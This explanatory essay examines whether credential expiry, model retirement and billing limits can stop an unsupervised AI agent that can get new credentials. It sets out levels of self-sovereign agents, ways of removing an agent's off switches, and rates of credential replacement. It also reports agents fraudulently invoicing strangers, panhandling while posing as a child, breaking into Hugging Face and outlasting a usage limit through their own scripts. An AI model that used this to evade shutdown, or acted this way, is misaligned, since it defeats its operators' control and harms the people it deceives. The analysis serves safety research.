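# Whether credential expiry still limits an AI agent that can obtain new credentials

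## What an unsupervised agent needs, and how each thing runs out

An AI agent is a language model plus everything around it that lets it act, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. On its own, the model answers one prompt with text and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. Many developers call the surrounding software the harness. It sends text to the model, carries out the commands that come back (such as running a program or opening a web page), adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until a stopping rule applies.

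No step in that loop needs a person, so an agent can keep running after its operator stops paying attention. This can happen when someone schedules a job and then leaves the company, or when a small firm closes with three months of server rent already paid. Safety researchers also worry about an agent that keeps working after its operator has lost control of it.

To keep running, an unsupervised agent needs a model to call, a machine to run the harness, money to pay for both, and accounts with the services it uses. It also needs stored state, which is the files, notes and logs it uses in place of the memory the model lacks. Other people supply nearly all of this, usually for a fixed term or until a balance runs out. They give access to whoever holds the right credential. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that the holder may use it, such as a password, an access token, a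 verified account or an API key, which is a long secret string that a program sends with each request.

### Lapse and revocation

A credential lapses when its term or prepaid balance runs out. Nobody has to act against the holder, so a lapse can stop an agent that everyone has forgotten. An issuer can also revoke a credential, which means deliberately cancelling it, but a person or an automatic check must first identify that credential as one to cancel.

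Companies do not always distinguish expiry from revocation. *Token expiration and revocation*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, uses "revoked" both for a token that has reached its expiration date and for one that the account's owner has cancelled. GitHub also cancels any valid token that appears in a public code repository, and anyone who finds a leaked token can submit it for cancellation without logging in. These cancellations are revocations even when no employee has reviewed them, because something about that particular token triggered them.

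Some credentials end in a way that falls between expiry and deliberate revocation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends API keys that belong either to a named user or to a service account (an identity for a program). According to its developer guide *Authentication*, a personal key stops working when its owner loses access to the organization. The administrator who removes a departing employee may never have heard of the agent using that person's key. For the agent, this is much like an expiry, except that nobody could have learned the date from the key beforehand. An older type of key, which belongs to a workspace, keeps working after its creator leaves.

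### The model

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on their provider's machines, and an agent reaches them with a key that the provider can cancel. Self-hosted weights, a copy of a model's parameters on a machine that the agent or its operator controls, need no such key. Whoever creates a Claude API key in Anthropic's console chooses when it expires: after three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days, a custom period, or never. Nobody can change the term afterwards. Once the key expires, requests fail and the holder has to create a new one, because Anthropic does not reactivate expired keys. Anthropic emails the key's creator a week before expiry if the term was at least 14 days, and a day before if it was at least seven. Keys with shorter terms expire without warning. An unattended agent won't see the warnings unless it can read the creator's inbox.

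Requests to a retired Claude model fail even if the agent's key is valid. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026 that the model would retire on January 22, 2027. Judging by the dates in their names, the versions that Anthropic retired during 2026 had lasted between one year and a little over two. An agent that always calls the same version therefore has perhaps a year or two before its requests fail.

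The interface can also change. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 removed three optional settings that control how random the model's word choice is, and a request that includes any of them now returns an error. Programs that request an earlier API version can still send the settings to older models, but models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any non-default value there too. Moving an agent from a retired model to its replacement can therefore require changing the agent's requests as well as the model name.

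Retiring a model does not always stop an agent that uses it. Databricks, a data company, gives its customers access to other firms' models. Under its *Retired models policy*, Databricks automatically redirects calls for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 19, 2026, at the same price. An agent that calls the old name on Databricks therefore keeps working without anyone changing it.

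### Money and the machine

Most organizations pay for the Claude API with prepaid credits. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, calls stop when the balance reaches zero and don't resume until someone buys more. Credits also expire one year after purchase, and no one can extend the date, so even a large balance can't keep an agent running indefinitely. Suppose an agent spends $2 a day. With $300 of credits, it runs out on day 150. With $3,000 bought all at once, it has enough for more than four years but stops after one year because the remaining credits expire.

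Auto-reload loosens this limit considerably. An operator can have Anthropic charge a saved card whenever the balance falls below a set amount. This works until the card expires, typically after a few years, or the account behind it runs out of money, which can happen much sooner. Some larger customers are invoiced monthly for past use, so their agents can run on credit for a while before the provider cuts off access over an unpaid bill.

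The harness needs a computer to run on, often a server rented by the hour or the month. If the rent goes unpaid, the hosting company will usually suspend the server after a grace period and later delete it along with its disk. Bulletproof hosting firms, which ignore complaints and many legal requests, also charge for their servers.

An agent can also lose machine time because a repository is inactive. GitHub runs programs on a schedule for repository owners, but according to its *Disable and enable workflows*, it turns off scheduled jobs in public repositories after 60 days without repository activity. This limit would presumably affect an agent that only reads web pages and sends email, but not one that keeps changing files in the repository.

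### Accounts and stored state

Agents often work inside a person's accounts through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a short-lived access token and, in many cases, a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. For example, a GitHub App's user tokens expire after eight hours by default, and the app uses a refresh token to get the next one.

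Refresh tokens can also stop working. Google's last only seven days for most applications that serve outside users and are still in testing. Organizations that use Google's cloud can also make their staff log in again after a set period of one to 24 hours. Google therefore tells developers not to use a person's credentials for long jobs on a server, because the program cannot log the person in again when the session ends, and the job fails.

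The OAuth 2.0 standard does not specify when refresh tokens expire. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2025), a draft extension of the standard by a Google engineer, distinguishes how long the user's permission lasts from how long a program may hold a refresh token without exchanging it, called the idle timeout. In Watson's example, the user grants 30 days of access and the program must exchange its token at least once every seven days. Each exchange restarts the seven days but does not extend the 30, so a token obtained on day 28 lasts only two days.

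Idle timeouts hardly matter to a busy agent. GitHub, for instance, cancels OAuth and personal access tokens that go unused for a year, but an agent that uses its token every day will never trigger this. A permission with a fixed end date does limit the agent, because when it ends, the user has to approve access again or the agent needs a different account. Opening one may involve an identity check, often called know-your-customer (KYC).

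Stored state doesn't expire by itself, but the files are on a rented disk and are usually lost when the machine or storage account is shut down. An agent that runs a website or its own email address also needs a domain name, which the holder has to renew, commonly every year. An agent that loses its domain can also lose other accounts, because services send login codes and password resets by email.

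### Short tokens and keys without an end date

Many of the things an unattended agent needs expire within hours or days, but much of this expiry has no effect on how long the agent can run. One example is workload identity federation, which Anthropic prefers to long-lived keys. The platform where a program runs, such as a cloud provider, issues it a signed statement of identity. The program exchanges the statement for an access token that lasts an hour by default, and Anthropic's client software repeats the exchange shortly before each token expires. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes these as tokens "that expire in minutes rather than never", but a program can keep getting new ones for as long as the platform issues statements and nobody changes the rule that accepts them.

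Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, has a similar chain. Its *GetSessionToken* operation returns temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 36 hours for an ordinary user, with a default of 12 hours. To call it, a program must present the user's long-term credentials, which AWS states "do not expire". The temporary credentials' short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but does little to limit a program that holds the long-term key. Estimating how long an agent will run therefore requires tracing each short-lived token back to its source and finding out when that source ends.

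Credentials often have no set expiry date. Anthropic offers "never" as a term unless the customer's organization has set a maximum. OpenAI's developer reference page *Projects* lists an expiry date field for each API key, which is empty if the key does not expire. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* also allows infinite lifetimes, although an organization or enterprise can block them. By default, under GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, the newer "fine-grained" tokens can reach an organization's resources only if their lifetime is 366 days or less. The older "classic" tokens have no expiration requirement. If a token breaks such a policy, GitHub refuses it access to that organization but does not cancel it.

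A credential with a fixed term expires on its end date whether or not anyone is watching. One that lasts until cancelled ends only when somebody cancels it or closes the account behind it, so an unsupervised agent may keep it indefinitely. Limits that take effect without anyone acting are therefore much weaker than they first seem. For an agent whose keys have no end date, the limits that remain are mostly bills and model retirements, and self-hosted weights and cryptocurrency wallets have no expiry date either.

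### Passive shelf life

An agent's passive shelf life is how long it keeps working if nobody, including the agent itself, renews its resources and nobody acts against it. Arrangements that ran automatically from the start, such as token refresh or auto-reload, count as part of the resource.

Suppose an operator abandons an agent with a model key that expires on day 30, server rent paid up to day 45 and a domain registered until day 200. The agent stops on day 30. Until day 45, the server keeps running a harness that calls the model and gets errors back, and the domain then points to nothing useful for months. When an agent needs every item at once, its passive shelf life is the shortest of the terms, here min(30, 45, 200) = 30 days. Paying the server rent a year in advance would not extend it, but a key with no end date would add 15 days, because the rent would then run out first.

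All of this assumes that the agent does nothing about expiry dates. Reacquisition means getting a working replacement for a credential or resource that has lapsed or is about to. An agent's resource acquisition capability is how reliably and quickly it can obtain money, computing power, accounts and access. Over a longer run, we can compare the agent's lapse rate (credentials lost per unit of time) with its replacement rate (credentials gained per unit of time).

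Does expiry still limit how long an unsupervised agent can run if it can replace expired resources or switch to ones that never expire? Or does the limit then depend only on how well it can acquire resources?

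## The argument that expiry binds only agents unable to replace what they lose

When a company's server rent falls due, someone pays it, and when a developer's key expires, the developer creates another. A capable agent might do the same for itself. The argument that expiry hardly limits such an agent has four premises:

1. Expiry removes only what an agent holds now.
2. Each thing that lapses has a substitute.
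3. A capable agent can get the substitute by opening an account, passing an identity check or using a stolen key.
4. Some holdings never lapse.

Therefore, how long an agent lasts depends on its resource acquisition capability and not on any expiry date.

Safety researchers have tested part of this. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) set out a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which included using money or other resources to get more computing power. An AI system could meet the threshold without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer. The researchers wanted the test to remain useful even if someone else had already leaked the weights, so they focused on what the system could obtain after that.

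### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. When a key expires, everything the agent has already started with it may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can outlast a cancelled task or a revoked credential, including queued jobs, scheduled triggers, reservations and other credentials that the agent created with the first one. In the paper's simulated tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in three runs where the controller had only cancelled the task or only withdrawn the permission behind it. The action failed when the receiving service also had a barrier at the point where it would take effect.

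Zhu and Wang mainly studied deliberate stops, but a credential's expiry would often leave the same things behind. Most of them don't keep an agent running for long. A queued payment, for example, goes through only once. A scheduled job that restarts the agent matters more, as does a second credential that expires later.

Premise 2 is true of generic resources. An agent that loses one rented server can use another, and several companies sell access to capable models. But a new account can't replace access to a particular person's inbox or a particular company's code. If a hosting company has deleted the only copy of an agent's notes, the agent can't replace them. It might keep running for months, which the argument would count as survival, but with no way to do the job its operator gave it.

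Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because getting a substitute usually requires somebody else's agreement. The clearest example is decentralized identity systems, where no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such systems use short expiry times because they have no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. The issuer therefore has to reissue credentials often, which works poorly for long-running agents. Each reissue also gives the issuer a chance to refuse. An agent that is refused needs another issuer or somebody else's credential, and premise 3 assumes that it can get one.

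Identity checks have been an obstacle in practice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but could not complete the whole process of copying themselves to outside machines and had particular trouble with identity verification. Those tests used older models than today's, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

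Premise 4 is about things such as model weights and cryptocurrency wallets. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines agents whose owners have died. The agents run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain, and pay their costs from their own wallets. Their keys never expire. Such an agent "can only go bankrupt", and anyone who adds money to its wallet can revive it, even decades later. Weights can also be hard to get rid of. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if someone publishes a dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored group of computers, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it.

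An agent's savings may have no expiry date, but someone may still be able to freeze them deliberately. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that nobody can freeze an account on a blockchain, although the exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can sometimes refuse a customer. But Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, which issue tokens pegged to the US dollar, can freeze those tokens and have done so.

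Premise 4 also fits awkwardly with the conclusion. If everything an agent needed lasted forever, the agent could run forever without acquiring anything, so how long it ran would not depend on its acquisition capability. In practice, running a model costs money. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about agents without human owners, describes finding and paying for computing power as the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents can copy themselves. People would have to build most of the other limits. An agent's weights and wallet may last indefinitely, but it still has to keep money in the wallet. Marino and Juels consider acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, because it is so easily exchanged for goods and services.

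### What "cancels" could mean

The argument is that expiry does not limit an agent that can replace its expired credentials. This could mean three different things, and the evidence needed to refute it depends on which one is meant.

Expiry limits at least some agents. The abandoned agent stopped when its model key expired on day 30, which is enough to refute the claim that expiry sets no limit at all. There may also be real cases. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that AI agents were bombarding the news site Futurism with requests for $20. The messages warned that someone would shut the agents down if the money didn't arrive, and in some of them the agent pretended to be a child. The warnings may also have been false, but if they were true, these agents depended on a stranger's $20 to keep running.

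On this view, expiry still limits an agent that can replace its credentials, and how long the agent lasts depends on how fast it loses and replaces them. An agent that fails one renewal in every hundred will probably fail sooner if its keys last a day than if they last a month. Researchers could test this by running identical agents with keys that expire after different periods. This reading would be wrong if shorter periods made no difference to how long the agents lasted, or if agents that were better at replacing credentials lasted no longer than the others.

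On this view, expiry dates stop limiting an agent once it is capable enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar claim about deliberate countermeasures: once an AI system can replicate reliably, monitoring its API calls or shutting down servers becomes "ineffective". An agent that could withstand these measures could presumably withstand an expired key too. A highly capable agent that stopped because of a lapse anyway would be evidence against this view, for example if its last key expired while its server was down.

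If "reliably" means that the agent always gets a replacement in time, the claim is true by definition. To make it testable, researchers would have to measure the agent's capability separately, such as by counting how often it can get a new server or account in a trial, and then observe how long it lasts. They could repeat this with increasingly capable agents. The results would favor the reading based on rates if shorter terms mattered less and less but never stopped mattering, and the reading on which only weak agents are limited if shorter terms stopped mattering entirely beyond some level of capability.

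### Four levels of self-sovereignty

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could come to satisfy most of these premises. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources and needs no ongoing human participation. It divides the path from ordinary agents to self-sovereign ones into four levels. The first three columns below describe those levels, and the last column applies the premises to them.

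| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it | Premises it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts, machines and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials | Only premise 1, which holds for any agent |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Controls its own funds, earns enough to cover its costs and buys services | Shutting down its host or closing an account that requires an identity check | Premise 4 for its wallet, and premises 2 and 3 for whatever it can renew with money |
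| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines, moves its keys and memory to them and resumes work | Taking copies down faster than it makes them, or a change that breaks every copy | Premises 2 and 3 for machines and hosting as well |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single company or government acting alone | Premises 2 and 3 even when services change |

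Qu and colleagues call termination at level 1 "trivial". This is roughly right for the agent itself, because its sponsor supplies everything and it can't replace what the sponsor takes away. But the leftover jobs and credentials that Zhu and Wang describe suggest that stopping all of the agent's effects can take more work.

The levels mostly measure how well an agent can withstand people who want to stop it, and expiry is a much weaker obstacle. A level 2 agent depends on one host, which can shut it down in a moment. But if nobody tries to stop it, the agent can keep paying the rent and buy more model credits before the old ones run out. An agent could therefore overcome most expiry dates at level 2, long before it became hard to shut down.

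The exceptions are things that money can't renew, such as a user's permission with a fixed end date or a model that its provider has retired. If a level 3 agent has 500 copies that all call the same version of a hosted model, they all fail when the provider retires it. To keep running, the agent has to switch to another model and perhaps change how it sends requests, which is the sort of adaptation that Qu and colleagues reserve for level 4. So level 4 is relevant to expiry even when nobody is trying to stop the agent.

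*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a prototype blockchain agent that still depends on a funder, an operator and certain individual keys, any of which could be used to halt it. A developer could remove these controls one by one. If the agent earned its own money, it would no longer need the funder. Keeping its keys in protected hardware, or splitting them among several parties, would remove the operator's control, and a committee could replace the single keys. A method for deriving new keys for "child" agents would let it reproduce. Each addition might look harmless, but together they would remove all of the agent's current off switches, although it would still depend on the blockchain. The paper therefore treats a way for people to vote to pause the agent as a prerequisite for letting it earn money and replicate.

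### Near-term, but not yet here

Qu and colleagues' central claim, made in April 2026, is that self-sovereign agents are "a near-term possibility". They argued that the separate parts already existed, including wallets, cloud servers that can be rented with cryptocurrency and agents that earn some money, but acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. Agents still made errors that built up over long tasks, and their attempts to improve their own code or instructions could break things that had worked. No good benchmark measured both an agent's earnings and its costs.

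Some of their evidence is out of date. They cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance-style projects. That result is from 2025, too long ago to show how much paid work today's agents could do.

Even an agent that does good work has to find someone to pay for it. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a test in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had spent about $2,800 on model calls and $360 on other transactions, and earned nothing. One agent sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. An agent short of money can make its position worse this way, since spam and fake invoices give people a reason to cut off its access. The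 test doesn't show that agents can't reach level 2, because three days is very little time to start a business.

Not all advanced agents try to become independent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hyperdimensional describes them as rogue but not sovereign, because they made no attempt to copy themselves or get other computing power, and their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, which OpenAI could still have unplugged. The agents were clearly good at gaining access, but we can infer little from the incident about whether they could have paid for and maintained a replacement. Hyperdimensional nevertheless considers self-sovereign agents inevitable and suggests that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities.

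Qu and colleagues also respond to the objection that cloud providers, platforms and governments will prevent such agents. They argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and hold its money in a wallet that depends on no single institution. They add that even a few such agents could matter, as happened with early malware.

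This reply may well be right about whether self-sovereign agents will exist somewhere, but it is much weaker evidence about how long any particular agent will last. If identity checks and account closures stopped 99 out of every 100 agents within a month, self-sovereign agents would still exist, but most agents that tried to become one wouldn't get far. That outcome fits the view that expiry sets a limit that depends on rates, and doesn't support the view that it sets no limit. Qu and colleagues themselves assume that controls on acquisition have some effect, since they propose watching for unusual patterns of automated resource purchases and checking for human involvement in sensitive settings.

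Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on three further assumptions. First, the agent must still be running when it needs the replacement. An agent can't open a new account after its only model key has expired, however good it is at opening accounts. Second, it must gain credentials and resources at least as fast as it loses them. An agent that can replace any single item may still be unable to keep up with all of them. Third, replacement must be worth the cost. An agent that spends $50 to renew access that brings in $40 can continue only until its savings run out.

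## Whether the agent is still running when it needs a replacement

A credential is critical if losing it stops the agent from seeking any replacement. An agent that loses its only model key can't do anything, but one that loses its login to a news site can open another account or read something else.

*ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency for AI agents, says that an agent that can't pay for model calls "cannot reason, cannot act". Chatfuel, a chatbot company, gives its customers an AI assistant that runs on the same prepaid credits as their chatbots. According to Chatfuel's *What to Do When You Hit Your Limit*, the assistant stops answering when the credits run out, which is when a customer might want its help.

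Whether a credential is critical depends on what else the agent has. If it has two model keys, neither is critical until the other lapses.

Security engineers have a related concept called "secret zero". *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), from SPIFFE, an open-source project that gives programs verifiable identities, describes how one secret in a company's systems usually protects another. For example, a password might unlock a vault that holds the password to a database. Secret zero is the secret that no other secret protects. For an agent, this might be the password to the account through which it bought its model key. Losing that password isn't necessarily critical, because the key keeps working until it expires and the agent can use that time to set up another account.

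### Four equally skilled agents

Suppose four agents each have a server with rent paid up to day 45. On any day that an agent tries to replace something, it has a 50% chance of succeeding.

- The single-key agent calls a hosted model with a key that expires on day 30. It looks for a new key only after the old one fails.
- The early renewer has the same kind of key but starts looking on day 23.
- The two-key agent has keys from two providers, which expire on days 30 and 60.
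- The self-hosted agent runs its own weights on its server, so it has no model key. It does nothing about the rent until the server stops.

If an agent can make n attempts before it stops, and each succeeds with probability p, its chance of getting a replacement in time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Agent | First lapse | Attempts before it stops | Chance of surviving the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-key | Model key, day 30 | 0 | 0% |
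| Early renewer | Model key, day 30 | 7 | 99.2% |
| Two-key | One of two model keys, day 30 | None needed | 100% |
| Self-hosted | Server rent, day 45 | 0 | 0% |

The single-key agent never makes an attempt, so its chance of survival is zero however skilled it is. Skill does affect the early renewer's chance, which would fall to about 30% if p were 5% instead of 50%.

The self-hosted agent keeps running past day 30 because it doesn't need a key to run. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes AI systems that copied themselves to other machines, including all of their model's parameters, and says such a copy can survive on a local network with no outside connection. But the agent still needs a machine, so when the host suspends the server on day 45, the model and the harness both stop. If the host allowed three days' grace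 and the agent noticed the unpaid bill, it would have three attempts and an 87.5% chance of success.

An agent that survives the first lapse can still be stopped by the next one. If the two-key agent also ignores its rent, it stops on day 45 even though its model key still works. If it pays the rent but never notices that its first key has failed, it stops on day 60. SPIFFE warns of the same danger in its own design, which uses two independent identity servers so that either can fail while the other keeps working. An organization could run on one server for six months without noticing that the other had failed. The two keys also need to be independent, since keys billed to the same card could lapse together.

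### Having an ability and being in a position to use it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet or ball, still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when every condition for serving is met, for example when she is on the service line with a racquet and ball.

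On day 30, the single-key agent still has the general ability to get a model key. If someone gave it a working key for an hour, it might well find another. But it no longer has the specific ability. Unlike the tennis player, who can go and buy a racquet, the agent can't even start looking for a key.

The single-key agent therefore fits the premise that a capable agent can get a substitute only in general, because it can't get one when it needs it. The argument depends on the agent being able to get a replacement at that point, since otherwise the replacement can't keep it running.

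*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) discusses properties that vanish as soon as they are tested. In one example, a sorcerer is ready to make a fragile glass unbreakable if anything strikes it. The glass is fragile, since it is exactly like other fragile glasses, but it wouldn't break if struck. The single-key agent's skill at obtaining keys is similar. The agent has the skill while its key works, but can't use it once the key stops working, which is when it needs a replacement. An evaluation that supplies a working model and tests whether the agent can obtain a key could therefore detect the skill without showing that the agent would survive losing its own key.

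Lewis also points out that a response can take time, so a process may begin and then break off partway. This can happen to an agent that starts seeking a replacement too late. For example, one that applies for a new account with a day's credit left may run out while it waits for the service to check its identity.

### The order in which things lapse

We can order an agent's main dependencies by how soon losing each one would stop it:

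1. **Model access.** The agent stops at its next model call.
2. **The machine.** The harness stops when the host suspends the server, often after a grace period.
3. **Money.** The agent keeps running until the next bill falls due or its prepaid credits run out.
4. **Identity.** An agent that loses a verified account or phone number can keep running until a service asks for it.

Suppose an agent's payment card expires on day 20 and its model credits run out on day 25. The agent sees that a charge has failed and has until day 25 to find another way to pay. If the dates are reversed and nobody has turned on auto-reload, an equally skilled agent stops on day 20, with a card that would have worked for five more days.

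Replacing one item on the list often requires the item below it. An agent may need an identity to open a payment account, money to rent a machine, and a machine to call a model. Losing an identity can therefore take a while to stop the agent. If an agent loses its only verified account on day 10 and its rent is paid through day 45, it has 35 days to find a host that will accept it without one.

A designer can also make an agent's activity on a blockchain stop as soon as the agent runs out of money. In an extension to the blockchain agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, the program charges the agent's account in every cycle and rejects the cycle if the balance is below a minimum. The agent counts as alive only while its key is valid, its activity record is advancing and its funds are above zero.

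### Agents that stop but keep their files

When an agent stops, its files often remain. On Draftbit, a service for building apps with AI, a task that runs out of credits stops at its next model call, but the agent's changes so far are kept. Draftbit tells customers to read the files before continuing, because a half-finished change may not be safe to publish.

The agent can resume only if a person or a scheduled process restarts it with working access. Adding money is sometimes enough. Chatfuel starts processing messages again as soon as the balance is above zero, and the blockchain agents that Hu and Fangting imagine would resume this way too. A scheduled restart alone doesn't help if the account still lacks credit. Warp, a company that runs agents in the cloud, marks a run without enough credit as failed and not retryable, according to its help page *insufficient_credits*. An agent set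 to restart every morning would therefore keep failing until someone added funds to the right account.

A scheduled restart can work if access returns by itself, as when a subscription's usage limit resets on a set date. It may also work if other software has renewed the key in the meantime. A script can make a payment or request a new key without calling a model, so an agent that sets up such a script beforehand depends less on its current key.

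In the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer reports that an OpenAI coding agent stopped at its subscription's usage limit in July 2026, but scripts it had written carried on with the work. The scripts used other keys from two providers and cost about $453 in one day at OpenAI alone. The agent probably wrote them before it reached the limit, although the developer believes it wrote them afterwards. The first script appears at the start of the log and the limit at the end, and the agent could hardly have written the scripts without access to a model.

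Other agents might also restart one that has stopped. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which an encrypted copy of a member could move elsewhere only after the group agreed that the member's host had died. The researchers describe the agents' systems as incomplete and don't report a rescue.

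Resuming is harder after a long stop because other credentials continue to expire. In SPIFFE's system, for instance, software that has been offline for too long has to establish trust with the identity server again.

### Renewing early

A defender of the argument can reply that a competent agent would note when its key expires and renew it a week early. This is a good reply for any credential with a known end date. The agent only has to track the date and pay for a short overlap, and ordinary software already refreshes its access tokens before they expire. On this view, the single-key agent is careless, and planning ahead is part of being good at acquiring resources.

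However, some failures give no warning. For about 12 hours one July, OpenAI mistakenly charged some prepaid accounts twice. Affected customers saw negative balances, and their requests failed with quota-exceeded errors. An agent that had checked its credit the night before would have had no reason to act. OpenAI later corrected the balances. A Google customer reported a similar failure in a forum post titled *URGENT*. The customer's agent stopped with an error about depleted credits, although the customer believed, perhaps wrongly, that the account had enough money.

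A second provider is better protection against surprises like these. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that Amazon's engineers prefer to have spare servers running before a failure, because launching new ones afterwards depends on more complicated systems, which are more likely to be failing at that moment. Getting credentials is one of the launch steps that can fail. The disadvantage is cost. When Amazon spreads a service over three groups of data centers, it pays for 50% more capacity than it needs so that any two groups can handle all the work. An agent with a second provider similarly has to keep money in an account it may never use.

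Early renewal also doesn't work when a provider is withdrawing a model, since there is nothing to renew. The agent has to find out about the retirement in time to switch to another model. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027. The agent can count on the model until then, but the actual retirement may come later, so it has to keep checking. Before retiring a model, Anthropic emails customers who use it through Anthropic's own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the dates themselves. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, normally emails its customers 14 days ahead.

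If another company gives only two weeks' notice that it is retiring a model, Databricks redirects requests for two more weeks, after which they fail. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Published accounts of particular agents that stopped for this reason are harder to find, perhaps because nobody is watching an abandoned agent.

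An agent also has to know what it depends on, which can be hard even for engineers. According to SPIFFE, the usual way to back up its identity servers is to have them share a database, which then needs certificates from another issuer. An agent that lists only its model key and server rent could easily overlook a dependency like this.

Masumori and colleagues set one of the agents they studied to wake every five minutes. Overnight it woke dozens of times at a few cents each, using most of its daily budget only to go back to sleep, so the researchers lengthened the interval. More generally, they found that a model that can solve a problem given to it as a task is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own survival. An agent might easily renew a key when told to do so by Friday, but never check the date if left alone.

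Planning ahead would not have solved these agents' money problems, because they earned too little. Each started with $600, and none earned enough to keep going before that ran out, so the researchers began giving them $15 a day. The agents had responded to their falling budgets by trying new ways to earn, but the first sale, of a $5 book, came only on day 85. Their lack of income supports the argument's emphasis on acquiring resources. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may be better at keeping themselves running. An operator could also make up for some of the poor planning by telling the agent to check its expiry dates every week.

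## How replacement and lapse rates set an agent's expected life

An agent that renews its key in time has to do so again when the next term ends, so its expected life depends on how often it must renew and how often it succeeds. Two simple models show how. In the renewal model, an agent replaces one credential at a time. In the copying model, it can also build up spare copies of itself. The rates in both are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of real agents.

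### Renewing one credential at a time

Suppose an agent needs one credential, which lasts T days. When the term ends, the agent gets a replacement with probability p, and if it fails, it stops for good. It is sure of its first term, reaches a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. Its expected life, meaning the average over many such agents, is therefore:

T × (1 + p + p² + …) = T/(1 − p)

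With T of 30 days, an agent that never renews successfully lasts 30 days, which is its passive shelf life. An agent with p of 0.9 lasts 300 days on average, and one with p of 0.99 lasts 3,000. A few long-lived agents pull these averages up. When p is 0.9, more than half of the agents have stopped by day 210, and only 28% complete all 12 renewals in a year.

Most agents need more than one thing. If an agent must renew three separate things every 30 days, each with a 0.9 chance, it renews all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Its expected life falls to 30/0.271, or about 111 days. To get back to 300 days, it would need about a 0.965 chance of renewing each one.

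Planning ahead raises p. With seven tries at 50% each, the early renewer had a 99.2% chance of renewing in time. If it has the same chance in every 30-day term, its expected life is about 3,840 days, or ten and a half years. With only one try per term, its expected life would be 60 days.

The length of the term matters just as much. An agent with p of 0.99 lasts 3,000 days on average with 30-day keys but only 100 days with one-day keys. An issuer that cut its terms from 30 days to three would cancel the gain from raising p from 0.9 to 0.99. These figures assume that p stays the same when terms get shorter, but it might not, since a daily renewal may be easier to automate.

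In this model, more skilled agents last longer, but expiry still limits any agent with p below 1 because its expected life is finite.

### Whether every renewal carries the same risk

The renewal model assumes that p is the same every time and that one success doesn't change the chance of the next. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a model of the same kind for agents working on tasks, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

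Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant failure rate, the combined results look just as they would if the rate declined during each task.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Some tasks therefore seem reliably easy for agents and others reliably hard.

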